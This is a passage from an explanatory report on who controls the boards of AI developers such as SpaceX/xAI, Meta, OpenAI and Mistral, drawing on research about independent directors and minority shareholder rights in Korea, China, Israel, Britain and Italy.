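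The same protection could help with safety, because a founder who can't lose a vote can delay a model or give up a profitable product without fearing a shareholder revolt. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, whose founders hold a narrow majority of the general votes through Founder LLC, has chosen not to develop image and video generation, partly to save computing power for research and safety. Anthropic's prospectus describes those products as commercially attractive. Even the Council of Institutional Investors accepts that founder-led companies can create a lot of value, and Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 to $201 billion.

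The argument works only if the founder's judgment is good, because founder control protects bad decisions just as well as good ones. NorthStar AM (2026), an investor that supported equal voting at Meta, argues that the share structure has repeatedly limited independent oversight and weakened accountability. For example, The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings.

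That settlement is fairly good evidence that Meta ignored a useful warning, but weaker evidence that equal voting would have led Meta to listen, because many ordinary shareholders may have been content with the profits. Founder control also doesn't remove the pressure to release models quickly. Musk and Zuckerberg don't have to fear their shareholders, but they still want to beat OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their boards can't make them wait for long.

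Common proposals for stronger boards do not change who chooses the directors. The Council of Institutional Investors wants at least two-thirds of directors to be independent, and Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Either would improve the information that reaches the board, but Musk would still choose the directors at SpaceX.

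### How an investor can have influence without a seat

Venture capital firms usually want board seats, as the investors in Trados did. But a large technology company that invests in an AI developer may be better off without one, because its nominee would owe duties to the developer and competition authorities might object. The company also has several other ways to influence the board.

An investor can send an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. Observers generally owe the company no fiduciary duties, only whatever confidentiality they have promised by contract. They can argue openly for the investor's interests, and the directors will know what the investor thinks before they decide. Glein observed SpaceX's board for some 16 years before he became a director, long enough to have had plenty of influence.

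An investor can also negotiate consent rights, like those of Ken Moelis, and information rights, which entitle it to accounts, forecasts or technical plans. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of an AI developer and has no board seat. If the developer needs its consent to rent computers from a competitor, the cloud company can block the decision it cares about most without having a vote on the board.

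An investor may also influence the board without formal rights if the developer depends on it heavily enough. Microsoft had neither a seat nor a vote when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but it offered him a new lab to run. Fan and Nguyen add that OpenAI's employees told the board in a letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. The directors couldn't ignore Microsoft because it was ready to employ the whole company.

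After Altman returned, Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave the seat up in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and the role was no longer necessary. Another likely reason was that competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership, and having an observer on the board made Microsoft look more like an owner. Apple had reportedly been about to get an observer too, but OpenAI decided to hold regular meetings with its partners instead of giving them observer seats.

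Microsoft lost little influence by leaving OpenAI's boardroom, because it was still the company's largest outside investor and main supplier of computing power. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, though not control. Microsoft had no place in the boardroom for most of that time.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the three cloud companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue. The companies had also negotiated various rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to limit the developer's dealings with others, and some had access to confidential technical and business information.

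The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers, most of the money comes back as revenue. The developer's engineers also write their software for the investor's chips, which makes moving to another supplier slow and expensive. The staff were concerned that these arrangements could make it harder for developers to switch and deprive other companies of computing power and skilled workers, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

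A large bill for computing power gives a board a reason not to delay a profitable model, even if no director has ties to the supplier. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic have the same effect.

### When an investor is also a competitor

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. The FTC and the Justice Department also apply it to firms, so an investor can't avoid the ban by sending a different employee to each board. In January 2025 the two agencies told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that investors should not be able to use board observers to get around it either.

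The law against competitors sharing a director is meant to stop them from coordinating their prices or plans through that person. It applies regardless of the director's loyalty to either company. If companies start competing after a director's election, the director generally has a year to leave one of the boards.

Donald Harrison, a Google executive, left SpaceX's board on November 4, 2026. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* reports that he had joined in 2015 as part of Google's investment. SpaceX had no AI models then, but it became a competitor of Google's Gemini when it bought xAI, nine months before Harrison resigned. In CNA's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board*, Musk attributes the resignation to too many conflicts of interest with Google's parent, Alphabet. SpaceX said that Harrison had no disagreement with the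 company.

SpaceX counted Harrison as an independent director until he left. Its board had checked that payments between SpaceX and Google stayed within Nasdaq's limit. Nasdaq's rules don't automatically rule out a director as independent for working at a competitor.

Google had faced a similar problem at Uber. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, left Uber's board in 2016, when both companies were developing self-driving cars. According to the Taipei Times' *Google’s top lawyer resigns from Uber’s board amid rivalry over new vehicles* (2016), he said Google remained an enthusiastic investor. Google has also kept its stake in SpaceX, about 555 million shares. The ban on shared directors removes a competitor from the boardroom but leaves its financial interest and contracts in place.

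### Hong Kong and France

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong's exchange requires at least three independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board. New York's exchanges normally require an independent majority but exempt controlled companies such as SpaceX, which could fill most of its board with Musk's employees. Hong Kong has no such exemption, so a company with nine directors must always have at least three independent ones.

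Hong Kong's definition of independence also covers ties to appointers more directly. The exchange considers whether a director has recently had a connection with a major shareholder, and whether the director is on the board specifically to protect someone whose interests differ from those of the shareholders as a whole. Neither factor automatically disqualifies a director, but they would cast doubt on the independence of Joan Pettit, the invented director who owed four board seats to one fund.

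MiniMax has a class of shares with extra votes, but when its shareholders elect or remove an independent director, the exchange's rules count every share once. A founder with 20% of the shares in such a company might therefore control most votes on other matters but only 20% of the vote on independent directors. At Zhipu every share has one vote on everything, so a shareholder would need a much larger stake to control its board. Alibaba, which develops the competing Qwen models, has invested in both companies.

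Mistral, the leading French developer, is private, so no exchange's independence rules apply to it. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, and ASML's chief financial officer took it. ASML says the committee advises on strategy and technology. The seat lets ASML give Mistral its views regularly, much as an observer seat would, and ASML's stake gives Mistral a reason to consider them.

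| Developer | Who can fill seats | Seats | Independence exemptions used | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | All 8, including 5 by class right | Pay and nominating committee | November 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | All 12 | None for board majority, pay or nominations | April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Shareholders, some with extra votes | Extra votes don't count for independent seats, at least a third of the board | None available to controlled companies | January 2026 |
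| Zhipu | Shareholders, with one vote per share | All | None available to controlled companies | January 2026 |
| Mistral | ASML, for its own representative | 1 on the strategic committee | Not listed | September 2025 |

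## How well do independent directors chosen by a controller restrain it?

Independent directors seem to restrain a controller to some extent, even when the controller picks them. Companies with more independent directors tend to be worth more, and share prices rose when a Korean law made large companies appoint them. But these directors almost never vote against a proposal, and some of them later get posts at the controller's other companies. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, and nearly all of it concerns controllers who take money from other shareholders.

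### Companies with a dominant shareholder in 22 countries

A controller can profit at other shareholders' expense by having the company trade with another business the controller owns, at a price that favours that business. Economists call this tunnelling. Investors who expect tunnelling will pay less for the company's shares, so a board that prevented it should raise the share price.

In *Does Board Independence Matter in Companies with a Controlling Shareholder?* (2009), Dahya, Dimitrov and McConnell looked for this effect among 799 large listed companies in 22 countries at the end of 2002. Each company had a dominant shareholder, defined as one with at least 10% of the votes and more than anyone else. At that threshold, some of these shareholders probably couldn't have filled the board alone. The researchers collected biographies of nearly 8,000 directors and counted a director as independent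 only if they found no tie to the dominant shareholder. Ties included working for the company, working for another business in which the shareholder owned 10%, and having the shareholder's surname.

The measure of value was a version of Tobin's q, which compares what investors would pay for a company with the assets in its accounts. This version is the market value of the shares plus the book value of the debts, divided by the book value of the assets. A company with $1 billion of assets, $600 million of debts and shares worth $900 million has a q of 1.5.

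The average q was 1.57 at companies where more than two-thirds of directors were independent of the dominant shareholder, and 1.32 where fewer than a third were. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as size, industry and sales growth, one more independent director on a board of ten was associated with about $40 million of extra value per $1 billion of assets. The main results disappeared when the researchers only distinguished executives from other directors, so higher value was linked to independence from the dominant shareholder rather than to having fewer managers on the board.

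The researchers also scored each country's protection of shareholders by multiplying an index of legal rights by an index of enforcement. In the nine countries with the weakest protection, among them Mexico, Italy and South Korea, companies with independent boards had clearly higher values. In the eight with the strongest protection, including the United States and Britain, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Courts in those countries may already stop the worst deals, leaving less for directors to do. But the sample included only 16 American companies, so it is weak evidence about the US. SpaceX has made it very hard for its shareholders to sue, so the results from countries with weak protection may be a better guide to its board than the American average.

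### Do better companies choose more independent boards?

The Greek state owned 75% of the lottery operator OPAP in 2003, but eight of the company's eleven directors had no tie to the state, an unusually independent board for Greece. OPAP's Tobin's q that year was 4.67, against a Greek average of 1.88. Dahya and colleagues present OPAP as a success for strong boards. But a lottery business can be very profitable under almost any board, which could explain the high value. The state was also selling its shares to the public, so it may have wanted independent directors to reassure buyers.

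The same problem affects the whole study by Dahya and colleagues. Controllers have the most reason to appoint independent directors when they want to sell shares, because buyers will pay more if they expect fair treatment. Dahya and colleagues expect controllers to do this mainly at companies with major growth opportunities that need outside money, and investors would value such companies highly anyway. Companies in the sample that issued new shares had more independent boards, by about five percentage points. A controller who never meant to cheat anyone also gives up little by appointing independent directors, and directors who care about their reputations may turn down seats at badly run companies.

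Dahya and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether high company value was causing board independence, and concluded that it wasn't. This kind of test requires finding something that affects a company's board but has no other effect on its value, which is difficult. Black and Kim (2011), in *The effect of board structure on firm value*, list the work among studies that can't establish cause and effect.

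### Korea's 2-trillion-won threshold

Korea provided a stronger test in 1999, when it reformed company boards after the Asian financial crisis. Companies with assets above 2 trillion won, about $2 billion, had to fill half their board seats with outside directors, while smaller companies had to fill a quarter. The larger companies also needed a committee to nominate outside directors, and an audit committee with an outside chair and at least two-thirds outside members. Before 1998, few Korean companies had any outside directors.

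A company just above the size threshold probably resembles one just below it in most ways, except that the law forced the larger one to change its board. If the larger companies' shares rise when the government announces the rule and the smaller companies' shares don't, the rule is the most likely cause. Better companies choosing better boards can't explain the difference, because the law required the change.

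The government's August 1999 draft set the threshold at 1 trillion won, so Black and Kim compared 54 companies that had assets of 1 to 4 trillion won with 47 that had between half a trillion and 1 trillion. As details of the reforms emerged between June and August, the larger companies' share prices rose about 15% more. Black and Kim found no similar gain for large companies in six other East Asian economies, so a regional recovery doesn't explain it. They also compared companies on either side of the final 2-trillion threshold. The larger companies' seven-month gain was bigger than in any other seven-month period between 1996 and 2004, and it lasted until the end of 2004.

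This is good evidence that public shareholders benefited, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison at the final threshold implies a share-price gain of 46% for a typical large company, three times the other estimate. Prices also jumped before most boards had changed, because the requirement for half the board took effect only in 2001. The jump therefore reflects what investors expected of the new directors, although they didn't revise those expectations once the directors were at work.

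The law introduced the new committees at the same time as the outside directors, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Black and Kim followed companies of all sizes over several years and found that having outsiders as half the board was associated with an 8% higher q, and having an audit committee with a further 4%. But many of those companies had made the changes voluntarily, so the changes may not have caused the higher q.

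Black and Kim also couldn't tell whether the companies became more valuable overall or their controllers took less, though public shareholders gain either way. The trade group for Korea's big family-controlled businesses opposed the reforms, which suggests the families didn't expect to benefit.

*Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value* (Black, Jang and colleagues, 2015) investigated where the gain came from. Many large Korean companies belong to a chaebol, a family-controlled group of businesses that often trade with each other. Suppose a family owns 10% of a carmaker and 50% of its parts supplier. If the carmaker overpays for parts by $10 million, the family loses $1 million on its carmaker stake but gains $5 million on its supplier stake. The carmaker's other shareholders therefore have more to gain from a strong board than the supplier's do.

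Share prices followed this pattern. Large companies in the carmaker's position gained about 30% as the reforms emerged, while those in the supplier's position gained 5% to 10%. Profits and share prices suggested that better-governed companies traded on fairer terms within their groups, but the researchers found no sign that better governance reduced the amount of that trade. They couldn't observe the terms directly, and their measure of governance covered disclosure and shareholders' rights as well as boards. Dahya and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer deals with related parties at companies with more independent boards. The number of such deals may be a poor measure of how much a controller takes, because it includes fair deals as well as unfair ones.

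### What a share price leaves out

These results are relevant to SpaceX's dealings with Tesla, where SpaceX's public shareholders would lose if the company overpaid. They are much less relevant to deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

Suppose independent directors make an AI developer test a model for two more months, which costs it $500 million in sales. If the tests prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, the company may never recover that money. Its share price falls, so a study that judges boards by company value would count the decision against independent directors, and it could give a high score to a board that approved the release without reading the test results.

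A share price reflects harm that the company expects to pay for. Meta's settlement over children's safety will be expensive, so a board that had prevented the problem might have served shareholders as well as children. But shareholders bear only part of the cost of a very large disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

Directors may also find it harder to resist a controller over safety than over money. Public shareholders lose when a controller makes the company overpay for something, and the law gives them some means to object. But they may support a controller who wants to release a profitable model early, and a director who opposes the release could then be alone against both. A director's success in preventing tunnelling therefore doesn't show that the same director could delay a launch.

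### What directors can hope for afterwards

*Beyond Beholden* (Lin 2019) distinguishes two ways in which a controller can influence directors who have no other tie to it. Directors may feel grateful for the seat or afraid of losing it. They may also hope for posts at other companies the controller owns, and this hope can influence directors who wouldn't mind losing their present seat. Courts and scholars had concentrated on gratitude and fear, which are both plausible, since the typical director of a company in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, earned about $203,000 in 2017.

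To find out how often controllers offered such posts, Lin collected 88 freezeouts that 77 controllers of Delaware companies announced between 2000 and 2014. In each of these buyouts, a committee of independent directors reviewed the controller's offer. Lin traced the careers of the 222 directors who sat on these committees.

Of the 222 directors, 45 (20%) served at some point as a director or senior executive of at least one other company under the same controller's influence. Twenty-five of them (11% of the total) took up a new post of this kind after the buyout, and only four of those 25 had held one before it. A check of directors' past ties would therefore have found no such post for the other 21.

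One of the deals was Ronald Perelman's 2011 purchase of the rest of M&F Worldwide, which led to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2014 ruling on freezeouts. Paul Meister chaired the committee that negotiated with Perelman. Three months after the deal closed, he was invited onto the board of another company in which Perelman had a large stake, and in 2014 he became president of Perelman's holding company. A second committee member joined the board of Revlon, which Perelman also controlled, within a year of the deal. The Court of Chancery said that a later directorship would matter only if someone had offered or discussed it before the committee approved the deal. Under that standard, a court would catch a bribe but could miss a director who hoped for a reward that nobody had mentioned.

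Controllers differ greatly in their ability to offer directors other posts. Of 15 individuals who controlled several public companies, 13 had given another post to at least one committee member, compared with fewer than one in twenty controllers with a single public company. Musk has several companies with posts to fill and Zuckerberg has one, so the hope of another post should matter more at SpaceX than at Meta. It should also matter when a venture capital fund appoints directors, because funds fill seats at many companies.

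Lin's figures probably understate the number of later posts, since many private companies don't report whom they employ. But they don't prove that the directors earned those posts by being compliant, because a controller might also rehire a tough negotiator out of respect. Every deal in the sample went through, so Lin couldn't compare these directors with directors who had refused a controller's offer. Lin also didn't test whether shareholders got a worse price when a committee member later worked for the controller. Even so, the possibility of a reward is a problem for Senate Bill 21, the 2025 Delaware law that lets committees like these approve most of a controller's other conflicted deals.

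### How often directors vote no

Most countries don't make companies disclose how individual directors vote, but China has required listed companies to report independent directors' votes since 2004. Independent directors must make up at least a third of these companies' boards, and large shareholders or managers often nominate them.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, searched company reports from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals on which at least one independent director had voted against or abstained. This happened at roughly 0.6% of board meetings, and only about 6% of independent directors did it even once. Of the disputed proposals, 92% passed.

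When a board's independent directors split, younger directors, lawyers, and those with more press coverage or more seats on other boards were more likely to dissent. Directors who shared a background with the company's leaders, such as a former employer or home province, were less likely to dissent. Heads of other companies were among the least likely. Only 14% of independent directors in China were executives of other companies, compared with about half in the US, so American boards such as Meta's might produce even less dissent.

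Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term, who still needed the company's support for another, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their final term. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for industry experience. This is some of the best evidence that wanting to keep a seat affects how directors vote, because the directors being compared were voting on the same proposal.

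Directors who dissented were less likely to stay on the board. Companies reappointed 45% of dissenters and 56% of other directors, and 11% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7% of the others. Some dissenters may have chosen to leave because they distrusted the company.

Over the next three years, dissenters also gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board, though the benefit went mainly to people who were not yet well known. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* treats this as a sign that directors benefit from a reputation for vigilance. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* also uses Chinese data, but reports that although investors value vigilant directors, the market for board seats doesn't reward them in the long run, perhaps because the controllers who fill those seats prefer directors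 who are easier to manage.

Fear of regulators may be a more dependable motive. In companies that regulators had punished, 44% of independent directors received a penalty too, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced a director's risk of a penalty to about 31%. Ding and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese independent directors were more likely to vote against management after regulators penalised someone in their network for negligence. The effect lasted a long time and was stronger when the two directors had the same profession. American directors who approve a dangerous AI model have less to fear, especially if a public benefit corporation's limits on liability protect them.

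A losing vote can still be useful if people hear about it. When companies in China disclosed a dissent, their share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% on average around that time, banks then lent them less, and the market regulator almost always opened an investigation. American companies have no duty to publish such votes. The public learned from trial testimony by the chair of OpenAI's safety committee that the committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed.

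### Does it matter who appointed the dissenter?

In *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas*, Malenko, Masulis and Wang (2026) assembled a much larger set of Chinese records, with 10.8 million votes by directors of 3,658 companies between 2005 and 2018. They sorted directors by who had put them on the board. Some represented the largest shareholder, and others a minority shareholder with a substantial stake.

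| Director | Dissent on all proposals | Dissent on major deals with related parties |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the largest shareholder | 0.04% of votes | 0.05% of votes |
| Independent | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Represents a minority shareholder | 0.32% | 0.78% |

Independent directors opposed major related-party deals about twice as often as the largest shareholder's own representatives, and minority shareholders' representatives opposed them seven times as often as independent directors. This could be because companies with more disputes attract minority representatives, but minority representatives with larger backers also dissented more than other directors voting on the same proposal. Minority representatives are not neutral, because they represent someone with money at stake, but their backer is not the largest shareholder. Proposals to give public shareholders a say over some independent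 directors aim to give those directors such a backer too.

Even the minority representatives voted for more than 99% of related-party deals. Malenko and colleagues warn that such figures can mislead, because directors may get a bad proposal changed or dropped before the vote. All seven Chinese directors they interviewed said that directors are active before board meetings. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't show how much the directors argued beforehand.

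A change in disclosure rules made it possible to test this. After 2014, companies on the Shenzhen exchange had to report opposition from shareholders owning less than 5% more prominently than companies in Shanghai did. This made small shareholders' opposition at shareholder meetings more embarrassing, though it gave them no new votes. Afterwards, Shenzhen boards with directors representing holders of 4% to 5% considered fewer major related-party deals than comparable Shanghai boards. The estimate implies that one such director on a board of nine reduced these deals' share of all proposals by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%. The researchers found no clear effect for directors whose backers owned 5% to 6%, just outside the rule.

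Deals that needed no shareholder vote also became rarer, probably because an unhappy minority shareholder could oppose the company's other proposals. This is good evidence that some directors restrain a controller without voting against it. But their influence came from backers who could oppose the controller at a shareholder meeting, and independent directors whom the controller chose may have no such backers. The largest shareholder in these Chinese companies owned 36% on average, so it could lose a vote. Musk and Zuckerberg hold most of the votes at their companies' shareholder meetings, so a director who took a dispute there could embarrass them but could not win without their votes.

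## Can someone other than the controller select the independent directors?

Several countries let public shareholders choose or reject some of a company's independent directors, and start-ups often fill one seat by agreement between founders and investors. The best evidence that such rules affect how directors behave comes from Italy, which reserves at least one board seat for a list of candidates with no connection to the winning side. Directors from these minority lists oppose proposals more often than their colleagues do. But shareholders choose them to protect shareholders' money, and being chosen for that purpose doesn't qualify them to judge whether an AI model is safe.

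### Why the choice matters

In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that directors can't be relied on to protect public shareholders unless those shareholders affect who gets or keeps a seat. Directors need both less reason to please the controller and some reason to please the public shareholders. A fixed term would provide only the first. If the fund that appointed Joan Pettit couldn't remove her for three years, she could safely oppose it for a while, but the public shareholders still couldn't reward her for doing so.

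An enhanced-independence director is an independent director whose election or retention depends at least partly on public shareholders. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue for such directors partly from the history of companies without a controller. Chief executives at these companies once strongly influenced who joined the board, and investors came to see this as a problem even when the directors had no business ties to management. After the energy company Enron collapsed, new rules gave independent directors control of nominations. If a chief executive's informal influence can weaken a board, a controller's complete power over elections should weaken it more.

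Directors care about their professional pride and integrity as well as keeping their seats, but if pride and integrity were enough, company law wouldn't need many of its other rules.

Their main example is Google's 2012 plan to issue non-voting shares, which would let the company raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated the terms with the founders, who could decide whether those directors kept their seats. Bebchuk and Hamdani think the committee's approval would have been more credible if public shareholders had elected two of its members, or had at least been able to reject them. The example shows that outsiders had little reason to trust the committee's approval, but it doesn't show that the committee accepted bad terms.

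In their view, a company should have at least two enhanced-independence directors, but never a majority. These directors would negotiate decisions in which the controller has a conflict of interest and could veto them, while the controller's directors would still set the company's strategy. At SpaceX, they could veto a merger with Tesla or the equipment leases from Antonio Gracias's firm. They would have no veto over the release of a new Grok model, because Musk and the public shareholders would usually both gain from its sales.

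### The powers to nominate, veto, elect and keep

Public shareholders could have any of several powers over a director. The power to nominate achieves little by itself if the controller has most of the votes. A veto lets them reject the controller's candidate but not install their own. The power to elect lets them fill a seat over the controller's objection. They might also be able to keep a director in office by re-electing that director or blocking an early removal.

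Bebchuk and Hamdani consider a veto for public shareholders the minimum, but doubt that it is enough. The controller would still propose most candidates and would know more about them, having seen how sitting directors behave in meetings. A shareholder with a thousandth of the company has little reason to spend money investigating a candidate. Public shareholders would therefore mainly reject obviously unsuitable candidates, and a director who wanted another term would still worry more about the controller than about them.

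They suggest a compromise in which the controller and the public shareholders must both approve a director's first appointment, but the public shareholders alone decide on re-election. The controller also couldn't remove the director early without the public shareholders' consent. This protects the controller from unqualified newcomers, because it must approve each new director. The compromise also requires a term limit, because otherwise the public shareholders could re-elect the same director indefinitely.

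The power of removal matters because a controller that can dismiss a director at will can undo that director's election. OpenAI's stockholders outside the Foundation can remove a few directors but can't choose the replacements.

| System | First election | Re-election | Early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by default | Controller decides | Controller decides | Controller decides |
| Britain | Public can veto, but only temporarily | Same as first election | Controller decides |
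| Israel | Public can veto | Public can re-elect alone | Public can veto |
| Italy | A minority list fills at least one seat | The director must win again on a minority list | Controller decides |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 to mid-1980s | Holders of low-vote shares fill a quarter of seats | Same holders decide | Same holders decide |

When the American Stock Exchange began to accept companies with two classes of shares, which the NYSE then refused to list, it required them to let low-vote shareholders elect a quarter of the board. Some companies kept the arrangement after the rule lapsed. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a count of 26 that still met the standard in 2012, including The New York Times. The same rule would give low-vote shareholders two of SpaceX's eight board seats and three of Meta's twelve.

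### One vote in Israel and Britain

As of 2017, Israeli law required public companies to have at least two "external directors" who were independent of the controller. Each could serve up to three three-year terms. Public shareholders could veto a candidate and, after an amendment, could re-elect a sitting external director against the controller's wishes. Bebchuk and Hamdani both advised the Israeli government on this system, so they are not neutral judges of it. They had recommended going further and letting public shareholders alone appoint these directors.

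In 2014, Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, introduced a double vote for companies with a controlling shareholder in what was then its premium listing category. An independent director needed a majority of all the votes and a majority of the public shareholders' votes. If the two results conflicted, the company could hold a second ballot 90 to 120 days after the first, in which the director needed only a majority of all the votes.

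Suppose a controller has 60 of a company's 100 votes and public shareholders have the other 40. The controller proposes a candidate, and the public shareholders cast 28 of their votes (70%) against and 12 in favour. With the controller's 60, the candidate gets 72 votes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority | The candidate wins, 72 to 28 |
| Majority of 66% | The candidate wins with 72% |
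| Israel's veto | The candidate loses, with 12 of 40 public votes |
| Britain, first ballot | The candidate loses, with 12 of 40 public votes |
| Britain, later ballot | The candidate wins, 72 to 28 |

Bebchuk and Hamdani also mention the option of a 66% majority for companies with one vote per share. The company then wouldn't have to work out which shareholders are the controller's allies. That could be difficult at Anthropic, where someone would have to decide whether the shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of two charities count as public. But a controller with 60% of the votes needs only another 6%, so most public shareholders could object and still lose.

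In Britain the controller would win the later ballot even if every public shareholder voted no. At the retailer Sports Direct, most independent shareholders voted against the chairman, Keith Hellawell, in September 2016 and again in January 2017, but the founder, Mike Ashley, used his majority of the shares to keep him in office. The British rule therefore lets public shareholders delay the outcome by a few months and embarrass the company. Some candidates would withdraw rather than go through that, but a determined controller can wait for the later ballot.

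Israel's re-election rule is stronger. Suppose an external director has blocked a deal the controller wanted, and the controller casts all 60 of its votes against another term. If 28 of the 40 public votes support the director, the director stays. In an ordinary American election, the controller's 60 votes would be enough to replace the director.

Such powers matter only if shareholders use them, and Israeli shareholders did not always do so. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 2012 study by Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh, which found that Israeli institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, did not vote in director elections even when the law gave them a veto.

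### Italy's competing lists

Shareholders in Italian companies vote for lists of candidates. The law guarantees at least one seat to the minority list with the most votes, according to the text in Pirelli's *Fascicolo normativa* (2026), a collection of rules the tyre maker published before its June board election. The minority list must have no connection, even indirect, with the shareholders who proposed or voted for the winning list. Without this condition, a controller could file a second list under a friend's name and take the reserved seat too.

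A company can give losing lists more seats than the law requires. Pirelli's charter allows up to 15 directors and gives four-fifths of the seats to the leading list, so on a full board that list takes 12 and the losing lists share three. The charter divides each losing list's votes by one, two, three and so on, and gives the remaining seats to the highest results. Suppose the controller's list gets 72 votes and two losing lists get 20 and 8. The larger losing list's results are 20, 10 and 6.7, and the smaller one's are 8, 4 and 2.7. The three highest are 20, 10 and 8, so the larger list wins two seats and the smaller one wins one.

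If nobody files a rival list, the controller's list fills the whole board. Filing one requires a minimum shareholding, which is 1% at Pirelli. *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* (Strampelli, 2018) reported that thresholds at Italian companies ranged from 0.5% to 4.5%. Even 0.5% of SpaceX would have cost more than $10 billion at the valuation it reached around its listing. An American version would need a much lower threshold for companies of that size, or a way for many small holders to file together.

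Italy's fund managers solved part of this problem through their trade association, Assogestioni. An outside adviser maintains a database of suitable people and draws up a shortlist, and a committee of fund managers picks the candidates. The association won't choose anyone who has been a senior manager of an investment company within the past year, or who has already served three terms in the same post. It nominates people for fewer than half the seats, because its members want to monitor the controller without taking over the company.

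The funds that formally file these lists usually own little of the company, but other investors vote for the lists too. Strampelli reports that the lists often win more than 30% of the votes, and that in 2017 they placed 74 people on the boards and auditing bodies of 32 companies. Sodali's *2025 Proxy Season Review Italy* (2025) reports that Assogestioni's lists received about 26% of the votes in that year's board elections and major shareholders' lists about 63%. Even so, most Italian companies had no minority director when Strampelli wrote. Consob, the market regulator, had counted at least one on 96 of 242 boards.

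### Do Italy's minority directors behave differently?

According to Strampelli, Piergaetano Marchetti and colleagues found in *Dissenting Directors* (2017) that minority directors were more likely to dissent than directors appointed by the controlling shareholder. Deals with related parties were the most common subject of disagreement. This is encouraging because those are the deals in which a controller can most easily take money from other shareholders. The higher rate of dissent also fits the Chinese evidence that minority shareholders' representatives vote against proposals far more often than independent directors do.

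Strampelli acknowledges that dissent is only a rough sign of independent judgment. A director who votes no may be trying to please an investor instead of the controller, which is no more independent. Companies where investors file a rival list may also have had more to disagree about to begin with.

Another study that Strampelli cites found stricter procedures for related-party deals at companies where institutional investors had placed a director on the board. How much a minority director can do depends on these procedures. Under the Italian rules he describes, a committee of independent directors must approve a large related-party deal, although a company can let its unrelated shareholders overrule the committee. On smaller deals, the committee only gives advice. Nearly two-thirds of companies had opted out of the rule that made the committee's view binding.

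The rules also don't require the committee to include a minority director. A controller could accept the reserved seat and then have independent directors it chose review its deals. Strampelli recommends putting at least one minority director on every such committee. Under Senate Bill 21, a controller in Delaware could also have its deals reviewed by independent directors it chose.

### How Italy is changing its system

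A 2024 law set rules for outgoing boards that propose a list of successors. If the board's list wins, shareholders vote again on each of its candidates. Two banks held the first elections under these rules in April 2026, and *La lista del consiglio alla prima verifica empirica (MPS e Banco BPM)* (Irrera, 2026) analyses the results.

| Bank | Board's list | Main shareholder list | Fund-backed list |
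|---|---|---|---|
| Monte dei Paschi di Siena | 38.8% of votes, 6 seats | 50.0%, 8 seats | 6.9%, 1 seat |
| Banco BPM | 58.9%, 10 seats | 30.9%, 4 seats | About 8%, 1 seat |

At Monte dei Paschi, the board left its chief executive off its list of candidates, and a shareholder nominated him on a rival list. The rival list won because two large shareholders, with about 17.5% and about 3.7% of the shares, supported it. Irrera calculates that the board would have narrowly won if the smaller of the two had switched sides. At Banco BPM, every shareholder who had voted on the lists, including those who had opposed the winning list, could also vote on its individual candidates. They rejected the board's choice for vice-chair.

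That second vote could be a model for boards that choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's does. The sitting directors propose a complete team, but someone else can remove individual members. The elections also showed that seats outside the winning list don't necessarily go to ordinary investors. When two powerful groups competed for each bank, the funds' candidates won only one seat in fifteen.

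In April 2026 Italy also loosened its rules for newly listed companies, which can abandon lists and let shareholders vote on candidates one at a time (Bauco, De Luca and colleagues, 2026, *Il decreto di attuazione della Legge Capitali*). A controller with 60% of the votes could win every one of those contests. Companies worth less than €1 billion can also switch if a majority of the other shareholders at the meeting agree, or if the shareholders who vote against it own less than 10% of the company.

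An earlier draft still guaranteed at least one independent director chosen by non-controlling shareholders, according to LCA's *Riforma del TUF. Approvato in via preliminare lo schema di decreto delegato* (2025). But Cleary Gottlieb's *Società quotate e governance societaria* (2025) said minority representation would be optional in some cases. The government wanted to make listing cheaper and more attractive. Critics in parliament replied that the reform strengthened controlling shareholders too much, according to the *Pareri delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2026). The founders of a fast-growing technology company would probably be among the first to use the new freedom.

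### Factions, leaks and thin turnout

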